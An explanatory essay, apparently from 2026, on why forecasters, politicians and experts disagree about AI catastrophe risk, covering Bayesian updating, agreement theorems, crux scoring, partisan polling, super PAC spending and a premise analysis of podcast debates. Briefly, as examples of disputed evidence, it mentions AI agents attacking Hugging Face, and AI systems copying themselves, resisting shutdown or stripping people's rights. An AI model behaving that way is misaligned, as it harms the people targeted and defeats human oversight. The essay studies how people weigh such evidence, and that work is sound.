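By the end of the study, the median concerned forecaster put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%. Suppose two people start from those figures and agree completely on how much weight to give each new piece of evidence.

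| Likelihood ratio both accept | Concerned | Skeptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.4% | 0.012% | 2 |
| 1 (no new evidence) | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
| 10 | 71% | 1.2% | 70 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 55% | 45 |
| 10,000 | 99.96% | 92% | 8 |

Evidence that both people regard as ten times likelier if the danger is real makes the gap between their probabilities more than three times as wide. The gap is widest, at 87 percentage points, when the evidence combined is about 58 times likelier if the danger is real. Their probabilities come close again only after overwhelming evidence. This happens without either person making a mistake. Both multiply their odds by the same number, so the skeptic's odds stay 208 times lower than the concerned person's. That difference looks small in percentages when both figures are close to 0% or both are close to 100%, and large in between.

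The camps share standards of evidence even when a bad accident moves them apart, though an observer might conclude otherwise. Reassuring evidence narrows the gap between them at once.

The two people can also come to agree about policy while their forecasts move apart. On the earlier invented assumptions, a 90-day wait is justified if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in 5,000. Suppose the wait removes 3% of whatever risk there is. For a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.12%, it lowers the chance by one in 28,000, so the skeptic should oppose it. Once the tenfold evidence raises the skeptic's estimate to 1.2%, the reduction is one in 2,800, so the skeptic should support it. Both people now want the same law, although the evidence has widened the gap between their forecasts from 20 percentage points to 70.

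### When one side reads the evidence as neutral

The outcome is different if the two people disagree about how strong the evidence is. Suppose the concerned person gives each new incident a ratio of 10 and the skeptic gives it a ratio of 1. After one incident, their estimates are 71% and 0.12%. After four, they are 99.96% and 0.12%, and further incidents will not bring them together.

A skeptic can read the evidence this way without being stubborn. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei saw a small version of something that could later be catastrophic. A skeptic might say that any complicated new software does strange things, so such an attack was about as likely whether or not AI is dangerous. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people's expectations affect how they interpret an event even before it happens. Asked to imagine an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person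 may picture it holding off a powerful government, while a skeptic may picture something that only technically meets the definition.

The two can converge even if the skeptic doesn't accept the full ratio of 10. If the skeptic thinks each incident is only twice as likely in a dangerous world, four incidents raise their estimate to only 1.9%, but ten raise it to 55%. Convergence therefore depends largely on whether the skeptic considers the evidence weak or worthless. People can partly test this by measuring how often systems that everyone considers harmless do the same things. But if the skeptic thinks that catching and stopping the agents shows that safeguards work, their ratio is below 1, and each such incident moves the two further apart.

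### Three theorems about agreement

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people who reason in this way have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's figure, each knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have quite different information.

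A medical example shows how this can happen. Two doctors both start with a 20% chance that a patient has a disease, and each runs one test that the other doesn't see. A positive result multiplies the odds by 4, and a negative result divides them by 4. The first doctor gets a positive result and says 50%, while the second gets a negative result and says 6%. Each can work out the other's result from the stated probability, so both combine the two results and return to 20% without exchanging charts.

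The example works because each doctor knows what probability the other started from and trusts the other to calculate correctly. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) lists four assumptions that Aumann used in his proof but did not state in the theorem, including that it is common knowledge what the shared prior is and that both people update on it by Bayes's rule. Outside mathematics, people rarely know this about each other. If I suspect that you are stubborn and you stay at 0.12% after hearing my arguments, I will treat that as evidence about you rather than about AI.

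Aumann's theorem implies that if a concerned person and a skeptic still differ after telling each other their estimates, at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed. Most likely, they started with different priors.

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that does not need that condition. It applies to two people who watch the same endless series of observations and update on it correctly. They may start with very different probabilities, as long as neither gives a probability of zero to anything the other thinks possible. As the observations accumulate, their forecasts of future observations will almost certainly become nearly identical. Andreessen's 0% would violate the requirement about zero probabilities if he meant it literally, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever one multiplies them by.

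The theorem is about observations, and two people can agree on those without agreeing on what explains them. According to *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), earlier research had shown that people who are certain how to interpret the evidence will eventually agree on the explanation too, under very mild conditions. In *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning* (2016), the same three economists proved that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about how the evidence relates to the truth can leave people with substantially different beliefs forever, and they worked out the conditions under which this happens.

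For example, suppose both people are almost sure that evaluators will catch 30% of new models misbehaving if the danger is real and 10% if it isn't. After thousands of tests, the rate settles at 20%. Neither of them expected this, so their conclusions now depend on the slight doubts they had about those two rates. If the concerned person thinks 20% is ten times more likely in a dangerous world, and the skeptic thinks it is ten times more likely in a safe one, they end up putting the probability that the danger is real at 71% and 0.012%. More tests won't bring them closer, because they will only confirm that the rate is 20%. The result is the same whether their doubts were one in a hundred or one in a million, because the tenfold ratios don't change.

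AI research is more like this case than like the doctors' tests. Nobody has seen a world in which AI caused a catastrophe, so nobody knows how often models misbehave in such a world.

### How much a crux is worth

If evidence is to settle the dispute, people should look first for the evidence that would tell them most. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, scores a possible crux by its value of information, or how much a person expects the answer to improve their forecast. In the formula, U is the catastrophe, c is the crux turning out true, and P(U|c) is the probability of the catastrophe if c is true:

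value = P(c) × D[P(U|c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U|not c), P(U)].

D measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q. Mathematicians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for a yes-or-no question it is

D[p, q] = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down, and this would raise her estimate to 28%. Her estimate must then fall to 15.7% if AI does not show this, because the two possibilities have to average out to the 20% she believes now. With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.00797 if the answer is yes and 0.00267 if it is no. The value of the question is therefore

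0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045.

That number is easier to interpret when compared with the value of an infallible oracle that told Alice whether the catastrophe would happen. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conditional Trees* that the oracle's value, the highest any question could have, equals the entropy of U, a standard measure of uncertainty. For Alice it is 0.217, so the question gives her about 2% of what the oracle would. Although that seems small, the concerned group's better questions had similar scores.

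People who are nearly certain have little left to learn, which is why the comparison with an oracle matters. For a skeptic at 0.12%, even the oracle would be worth only 0.0040, less than Alice expects from her one ordinary question. A consistent skeptic also can't expect to change their mind much. If they thought there was more than a 0.6% chance that evidence would one day bring them to 20%, their estimate today would have to be above 0.12%. A concerned person at 20%, however, already thinks a catastrophe probably won't happen, and can consistently give up to an 80% chance to ending up at the skeptic's figure. Ending up there would not show that they had been wrong to worry.

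The score accounts for how likely an event is, so a spectacular event scores poorly if a person considers it nearly impossible. A probable event also scores poorly if it wouldn't change the person's mind. One question in the study was whether, by 2030, AI would solve one of a list of famous problems in mathematics. The answer now appears to be yes, since the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list, was proved with AI in November 2026. But in 2023 the median skeptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The median concerned forecaster expected to be slightly less worried if it happened. The forecasters spent only about ten minutes on such questions, and they may react differently now that it has happened. Still, even remarkable progress in AI may not help settle how dangerous it is.

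McCaslin and colleagues developed better questions by interviewing 24 experts and skilled forecasters about what would change their minds. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, eight forecasters rated the new ones, on average, nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. One of the best asked whether AI systems would take away people's rights on a large scale, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. It was rated 3.6% as informative as an oracle, compared with 0.3% for the best of the popular questions.

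A related score, the value of discrimination, measures whether two people would disagree less once they knew the answer to a question. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI brought explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so their disagreement will end by 2030. People who think evidence can settle the AI disputes hope that most of these disputes are like this one.

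### Asking separately for evidence for and against

A single probability can also hide what people disagree about. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those three, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you can be sure that only one of the six sides has a star, so Lohn puts your "Belief" in a star at 1/6. You can rule out only the two blank sides, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. The two numbers differ because you don't know what is on the other three sides.

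Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The two answers and the remainder, which represents ignorance, add up to 1. For the die, the three values are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Dividing the evidence for by the total evidence for and against gives back the probability of 1/3.

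By this method, two groups whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 could find the case for catastrophe equally strong:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

If the two sides really held these views, they could stop arguing about whether AI might seize power and discuss why the skeptics are so confident that it won't. But Lohn shows only that these views are mathematically possible. The concerned forecasters in the study gave reasons for expecting a catastrophe, so Lohn thinks their figure for the evidence in favor would in fact be higher than the skeptics'.

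The extra questions also affect how to combine experts' opinions. Suppose that two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If each is ignorant about the rest, they have given two separate reasons to worry, and their combined Belief is 32%. If each has evidence against a catastrophe for the rest, their combined Belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used for conflicting evidence. A Senate committee that heard only "15%" and "20%" could not tell these cases apart.

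Lohn admits that it is an important shortcoming to have several rules, some of which can give strange results. Experts have also had less practice at judging the strength of evidence than at estimating probabilities. But the questions would help with the disagreement over Hugging Face, because the answers would show whether a skeptic thinks the attack proves nothing or proves something that other evidence outweighs. The answers would not settle what Congress should do about the 0.998. Lohn thinks high Plausibility might motivate stronger action, while Narayanan and Kapoor would say that ignorance does not justify restricting anyone, so they would still disagree about who bears the burden of proof.

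### The evidence may come too late

The outcome can't settle the dispute before Congress has to decide, because the skeptics will be proved right only if humanity reaches 2100 without AI causing its extinction, and nobody will be left to revise their forecast if it doesn't. Years without a catastrophe do favor the skeptics in the meantime, but less than one might expect. If a concerned person spreads their 20% estimate evenly over the years from 2027 to 2100, then after ten years without a catastrophe, and with no other evidence, their estimate should still be about 18%.

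So people have to rely on earlier signs, and the skeptics in the study would need very strong ones. Forecasters considered what they would think if, by 2030, AI had caused two disasters within three years, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing at least $10 billion of damage. The median skeptic said their estimate would then rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. That is a large increase and might be enough to change their view of the waiting rule, but it is still far below 20%. Evidence with a ratio of 10,000 might arrive too late to use.

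Defenders of the forecasting view can reply that people could score forecasts of the earlier steps in the argument instead. But someone then has to judge how well accuracy on those steps predicts accuracy on the last one. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a group's accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in its forecasts for 2100.

### Nothing in the theory fixes the starting beliefs

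Bayes's rule specifies how people should change their beliefs but not which beliefs they should start with. The skeptics in the study tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned from what happened to other species, such as large mammals on most continents, when human beings, a more intelligent species, arrived. Neither starting point violates the rules of probability. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, a paper on the theory of learning, concludes that such theories need substantive restrictions on what people may believe, beyond those of rationality, and proposes to base them on how people actually behave. Such restrictions might help economists predict who will agree, but they would not show which camp should have started with different beliefs.

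The gap between 0.12% and 20% is easy to overstate. Moving from the lower estimate to the higher one requires a likelihood ratio of 208, so it would take three independent pieces of evidence that each multiplied the odds by ten. If a field produced such evidence every year, people's starting estimates would soon matter very little. They matter for AI because strong evidence is scarce and the sides disagree about how much weight to give it.

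People who have no rule for choosing a starting belief may take one from those around them. Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for the median skeptic was whether superforecasters would raise their estimates of the risk, and for the median concerned forecaster, whether well-known alignment researchers would lower theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information than because they would simply follow their friends. That is a sensible way to use other people's judgment, but if everyone in a group waits for the others to revise their estimates, a lot of evidence could accumulate before anybody does.

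## The view that interests and group loyalty drive the disputes

If people wait for their own group to revise its estimates before they revise theirs, group membership may influence them more than arguments do. According to this last explanation, people adopt the view of AI that suits their income, employer or party, and find arguments for it afterward. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders gave an early version of this explanation in *AI Risks* (2023), advising readers to look past each faction's claims because the debate is also a contest over power and resources.

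In its strongest form, the explanation allows that everyone involved may be sincere. Andreessen's firm has billions of dollars in AI startups, Amodei's company sells itself as the careful one, and researchers who study AI catastrophes need grants from people who fear such catastrophes. For interests to drive the disputes, investors, employers and donors only have to give money and attention to people who already hold views that suit them. This would also help explain the bitterness over a delay of only two or three months.

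### Motivated reasoning and cultural cognition

Motivated reasoning is thinking that aims at a conclusion the person wants rather than an accurate one. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people can believe what they want only if they can make a case for it that would look reasonable to an outsider, so they search their memories and the evidence selectively to build that case.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks that group loyalty often drives disputes over risk. His theory of cultural cognition holds that people form beliefs about risks, such as those of guns or nuclear power, that match the beliefs of people who share their values. He places those values on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. Forming beliefs this way can be sensible for an individual, because a voter's opinion about climate change has almost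 no effect on the climate, but a voter whose opinion differs from their group's may lose friends.

Kahan, Ellen Peters and two colleagues tested a version of this on 1,111 American adults in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, first circulated in 2013. Some participants saw the results of a trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the others, though the cream looks good at first glance because 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table showing whether crime had fallen or risen in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the labels for half of each group, which reversed the correct answer.

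People who were good with numbers did better on the question about skin cream, whatever their politics. On the question about guns, people did better when the correct answer suited their politics. That advantage was about 45 percentage points among the most numerate and about 25 among the least. Kahan argued that skilled people did the arithmetic when the obvious answer was unwelcome and stopped early when it was welcome.

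The finding about skill has not held up well. A preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues in 2021 did not reproduce it. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested a large probability sample of Americans and found that people still favored answers that suited their politics, but that more numerate people did so no more than others. Even this basic bias may not come from group loyalty. Someone who already has decent evidence that gun bans reduce crime ought to be suspicious of a table that indicates the opposite, and will check it more carefully. Bayes's rule justifies some of that suspicion, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate loyalty from prior belief.

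Each camp may suspect that the other is more biased. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) tested this suspicion for liberals and conservatives. The researchers, who disagreed at the start, listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity, but the only one they could all accept was how far people change a belief when they see evidence against it. In two studies with 6,181 Americans, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about 0.05 standard deviations, which means that the average conservative was more rigid than about 52% of liberals. People with extreme views were also slightly more rigid than moderates. These results don't show that people are free of bias, but they give neither party much reason to call the other more closed-minded.

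### The money

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with money from Brockman, Andreessen and Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz. It wants one national approach to AI instead of a patchwork of state laws. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Public First, which wants stricter oversight, started a few months after Leading the Future. Anthropic pledged it $20 million in February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), and Amodei personally gave $1 million.

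Using federal records, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. They spent 42% of that on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had written a state bill to regulate AI. Bores lost in June, and the networks then became cautious. By October 26 Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and just 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the industry had noticed how much the public disliked it.

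Party loyalty explains little of this spending. Leading the Future backed Republicans whom Trump had endorsed in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, but its three biggest beneficiaries at one point were Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. The group chose candidates for their position on AI regulation. Investors protecting their profits would spend this way, but so would investors who sincerely believe that fifty sets of state rules would be a disaster.

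The advertisements are better evidence for the cynical view. Leading the Future planned to copy the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 campaign by running advertisements about whatever voters cared about, such as immigration, even if the advertisements never mentioned AI. A voter who sees such an advertisement can't weigh the donors' reasons for their position on AI, because the donors haven't given any.

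Each side also dismisses the other's arguments by pointing to its funding. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks has described alarm about AI as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. In the other direction, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets attacking people who warn about AI and, in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, traced much of the campaign to accounts with ties to the White House, Andreessen's firm and Leading the Future. Several lines of attack spiked just after September 8, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a widely shared warning.

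Both accusations are partly true. Safety groups have rich donors, as Johnston admits, and industry groups promoted the backlash. But a sudden burst of similar messages is weak evidence of insincerity, since honest critics also respond to the news, and a search for "extinction" would have found a similar burst from people worried about AI in the same week. Johnston also found people who posted heavily but had no known industry ties. Sacks has to explain why more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for slower development in July, although many of them would presumably profit from faster development.

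### The "hoax" posts

On September 14, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and compared it to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. By the end of the week, his allies were making similar claims. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* reports that Sacks repeated the hoax claim at a public event and spoke of an "orchestrated media campaign", and that Vice President JD Vance called the executives' pleas for regulation a "Trojan horse".

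Trump gave a new name to a view his allies in Silicon Valley already held. A week earlier, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", so the party was not simply taking its opinion from its leader. The episode is good evidence that loyalty spreads terms quickly, but much weaker evidence about how it spreads beliefs.

Ordinary voters provide a better test, because most had no settled view. In early March, 58% of Republicans and 61% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were very or extremely concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters, according to Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*. In the week after the posts, 29% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*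 (2026). The questions differ, so the polls don't measure how much opinion changed, but Republicans went from being among the most worried voters to being clearly less worried than Democrats.

Three polls asked more nearly the same thing, whether AI is advancing or developing too fast:

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov (2026), early June | 71% | 66% | 5 |
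| YouGov, late July | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| AP-NORC, September | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the AP-NORC figures. The gap grew fivefold in about four months, although part of the last jump may come from a change of pollster. Republican worry had already fallen ten points before Trump wrote the posts, so the posts can't be the whole cause.

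A longer survey series gives the loyalty theory its best support. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) tracks the share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In 2021, with a Democrat in the White House, the share was 45% among Republicans and 31% among Democrats. By June 2026, with Trump in office, it was 49% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, the people with the strongest party ties, account for most of the change since 2023. Evidence about AI seems unlikely to worry liberals and reassure conservatives at the same time.

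A partisan shift in worry about AI may still have a reason behind it. How dangerous a technology is depends partly on who supervises it, and people trust their own party to do that. The title of Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) suggests that Democrats now have less faith than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. A Democrat who worries more about AI because Trump is in charge of it may be following the party or may be reasoning about Trump.

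### Where party and profit predict badly

On many questions the parties hardly differ. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll, taken as the hoax posts appeared, in which 17% on both the right and the left thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The gap was wider on pausing development, which 44% on the right and 58% on the left supported. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey from later that week, found that views did not closely follow partisanship. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that in May, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted regulation to put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. But six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. Party seems to affect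 people's goals for AI policy less than their preferred means of achieving them.

Politicians also cross party lines. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's tax bill, and 17 Republican governors had opposed the ban (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 2025). The day after the hoax posts, Bannon told the conference where Sanders also spoke that his side would not give the AI companies a free hand, according to Correio Braziliense's *Por que Trump aposta na IA apesar dos crescentes alertas* (2026). Senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley have called for Congress to take up AI, although the Republican Speaker of the House doesn't want it to.

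Bannon's alliance with Sanders is strong evidence against the idea that people simply follow their party. It is weaker evidence against Kahan's theory of cultural cognition, which could explain the alliance by placing both men at the communitarian end of its second scale, where people expect the group to restrain the individual. But the theory's two scales produce four groups, which makes it easy to explain many alliances after the fact.

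The cynical view fits the executives least well. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk have all asked for limits on their own industry, and Altman wrote that pacing would be "well worth this cost". Worry explains these requests more simply than the plot Trump suspected. In the post that The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reproduces, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

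Sacks explains AI executives' calls for regulation as an attempt at regulatory capture. Others say that talk of dangerous machines is marketing before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Either explanation could be true. But people also ordinarily assume that companies resist regulation out of self-interest, so self-interest can explain an executive's position whether he opposes limits or asks for them. What executives say about limits is therefore not evidence for or against the theory that self-interest drives their positions.

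Brockman was president of OpenAI both when he funded the campaign against state regulation and when he joined Altman's call for limits. OpenAI's interests can explain both positions only if those interests changed in between, as they may have when the public turned against AI.

### What a motive proves

As with the charge of regulatory capture, a suspect motive is a reason to discount claims that others must take on trust, but not to reject arguments they can check. Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside Anthropic, so its stake in the outcome is a good reason to want outside evaluators. Motives also affect what people leave out, so an advocate can mislead an audience using only true statements. Courts deal with this by hearing both sides, which doesn't require either lawyer to be impartial.

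Even insincere reasons can constrain the people who give them. The political theorist Jon Elster called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Leading the Future's spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that it wants a "smart national regulatory framework". If Congress wrote a strict national law that replaced the state laws, the group would have to support it or publicly switch to another reason for objecting. Trump boasted in his posts of having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. This implies he accepts that the government should sometimes stop an AI company, and an opponent can ask him why that power should depend on who is president. Such constraints only work on people who are harmed by being inconsistent, and a politician with very loyal supporters may suffer little harm.

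If interests explain positions better than reasons do, positions should change when only interests change and stay the same when only the evidence changes. Comparing people's jobs with their views is a poor test of this, because people choose employers partly on the basis of views they already hold. Someone who already fears AI is more likely to apply to Anthropic, so worry among its staff doesn't show that their salaries caused it. A better test would follow people who change employers for unrelated reasons, such as a company moving to another city, and check whether their forecasts change within a year.

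An experiment could test how much group loyalty drives voters' opinions. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students either a generous or a stringent welfare plan and told them which party supported it. The students mostly backed whichever plan their party was said to support, and denied that this had influenced them. Researchers could do the same with Amodei's 90-day wait and a ten-year ban on new models, attributing each to Trump for some people and to Sanders for others. If changing the name affected opinions more than changing the policy did, loyalty would be the stronger influence.

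Nobody can run that experiment on Amodei or Sacks, but their critics could say in advance what a self-interested person would refuse. Sacks might propose a waiting rule that binds only the company with the most capable model, which is currently probably Anthropic. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would reject that rule but support one that slowed everybody. Amodei would also have an honest reason to object, since other companies could build dangerous models during the wait. His refusal therefore wouldn't prove that he was acting out of self-interest, but if he accepted, the charge of regulatory capture would be very hard to maintain.

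## Which kinds of premise divide the two sides

The five explanations predict that different kinds of premise will divide the two sides. If the sides have no common measure for their moral premises, they should mostly disagree about values, such as whether a company may impose a small risk of extinction on everybody else. If they lack common standards of evidence, each should keep rejecting the kind of support the other offers. If the disputes are about forecasts, people should disagree about what AI will do and what would cause it to do that. Rawls's burdens of judgment predict a mixture of dividing premises, since evidence, vague concepts and values can all divide careful people. The theory that interests come first predicts no particular kind of premise, because people who look for their reasons afterwards can take them from anywhere.

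### Taking arguments apart

Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, who work at business schools, tested this in *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026. They used almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Fridman usually talks to a guest for two or three hours, which gives the guest time to explain the reasons for their views.

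The researchers sorted each argument's premises into five types, much like the kinds of disagreement about the waiting rule: definitions, past and present facts, forecasts, causes and values. For example, the claim that superintelligence will arrive gradually is a forecast, and the claim that a personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages, as a spam filter does, is a causal premise.

Language models summarized what each guest said about AI's effects and risks, then rebuilt each argument as a chain of premises leading to a conclusion. They also added premises that the argument needed but the guest had left unstated. At each stage, a DeepSeek model and a Claude model did the task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final choice. This process produced 1,943 conclusions, about three quarters of which depended on at least one unstated premise.

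The models then labeled each conclusion optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. The researchers paired every optimistic argument on a topic with every pessimistic one, even if the two guests had never met. For each pair, the models checked whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they searched for premises that contradicted each other. A contradiction counted as a "root" if it did not depend on any others, and as "derivative" if it would disappear once the guests agreed about a root.

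Two doctoral students checked the rebuilt arguments by extracting arguments themselves from 30 of the summaries and then judging what the models had extracted from the same summaries. They accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found nothing invented. With an earlier version of the system, at least one student had been only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains. But the students worked from summaries that models had written, and they did not check the step that produced the main results, in which the models sorted contradictions into types. For that step, the researchers report only how often the models agreed. On existential risk, both of the first two models had found about 74% of the contradictions on the final list, and when they had found the same one, they agreed on its type about 85% of the time.

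### What the arguments clash over

The researchers compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, and 82% had incompatible conclusions. On average, 40.1% of the root disagreements in these pairs were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about facts and 11.1% about values. Most of the rest were about definitions.

Guests use some kinds of premise much more than others, so the table gives a baseline in brackets beside each share. This is the share each kind would have if contradictions were spread at random across the guests' premises.

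| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitions | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

Guests who disagree about extinction cite many facts, and their opponents mostly don't dispute them. The two sides clash over forecasts more than twice as often as chance would predict, and over values about a third less often than chance would predict. If incommensurable moral premises caused most of the dispute, clashes over values should have been more common than chance would predict.

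Contradictions about values are rarer than chance would predict only when root contradictions alone are counted. When derivative contradictions are included, values make up 16.0%, almost exactly what chance would give. So guests do contradict each other about values, but often only because they disagree about something else. For example, someone who expects no catastrophe will naturally think precautions are a waste, but might think otherwise if their forecast changed.

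Within a topic, optimists and pessimists also used a similar mix of premise types, which is weak evidence against the idea that the two camps form their beliefs by different methods. Pessimists' arguments had about half a premise more than those of neutral guests after the researchers adjusted for topic and profession.

In the debate about jobs, forecasts alone made up almost half of the roots. The economist Paul Krugman said that robots were not taking all our jobs. The investor Kai-Fu Lee said that software could already replace some routine office work and that displacement would speed up after about five years. Statisticians can measure whether jobs are disappearing now, and they can check later whether displacement sped up as Lee predicted.

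In the debate over AI companionship, by contrast, the models classified all three contradictions between Eugenia Kuyda and Andrew Huberman as clashes of value. Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, reported that 80% of conversations with its chatbot made users feel better at once. Huberman, a neuroscientist, worried about AI personas on dating sites because he values real human interaction more. He could accept all of Kuyda's measurements and still object. Across this debate, values and definitions were both above the baseline, but neither excess is statistically significant, as there were only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions to compare. For values, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9 percentage points below the baseline to 17 above it. The comparison still shows that the method can find a clash of values when the guests express one.

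### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. He expects systems to become as clever as a cat first and then gradually cleverer, so engineers can add guardrails at each stage. Engineers made turbojets safe this way, improving the design for decades without first discovering a general theory of safety. LeCun also expects many organizations to build AI at the same time, so people can use good systems against rogue ones. He says people have always found countermeasures to new technologies.

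Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that people would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a century or more. Mathematical proofs, in his view, can't give complete certainty, especially about a system that rewrites itself. He adds that people can recover from an ordinary security failure but not from extinction.

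The models found seven contradictions between these arguments, three of them roots:

- Will AI become more capable slowly enough for safety measures to keep up? (a forecast)
- Could good AI systems make a disaster recoverable? (a cause)
- Does the history of countermeasures apply to dangers that allow no second chance? (a fact)

The other four, including whether the turbojet or the perpetual motion machine is the better comparison, depend on the forecast. Koçak, Puranam and Truong conclude that the two men disagree over three questions people can research, not over values, since both treat human extinction as unacceptable.

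Comparing the two men's premises is more useful than hearing them talk past each other, but it makes the dispute look simpler than it is. None of the 23 premises listed for LeCun and Yampolskiy is a value judgment, so the comparison could not have revealed a clash of values. Their conclusions suggest there may be one. LeCun concludes that the risk is manageable, and Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee safety forever. A person could believe both, as most passengers do about airliners. Yampolskiy would reply that AI needs a stricter standard because a plane crash doesn't kill everyone, and he would be right. But deciding how strict the standard should be again means deciding how much risk is too much, which is a moral question.

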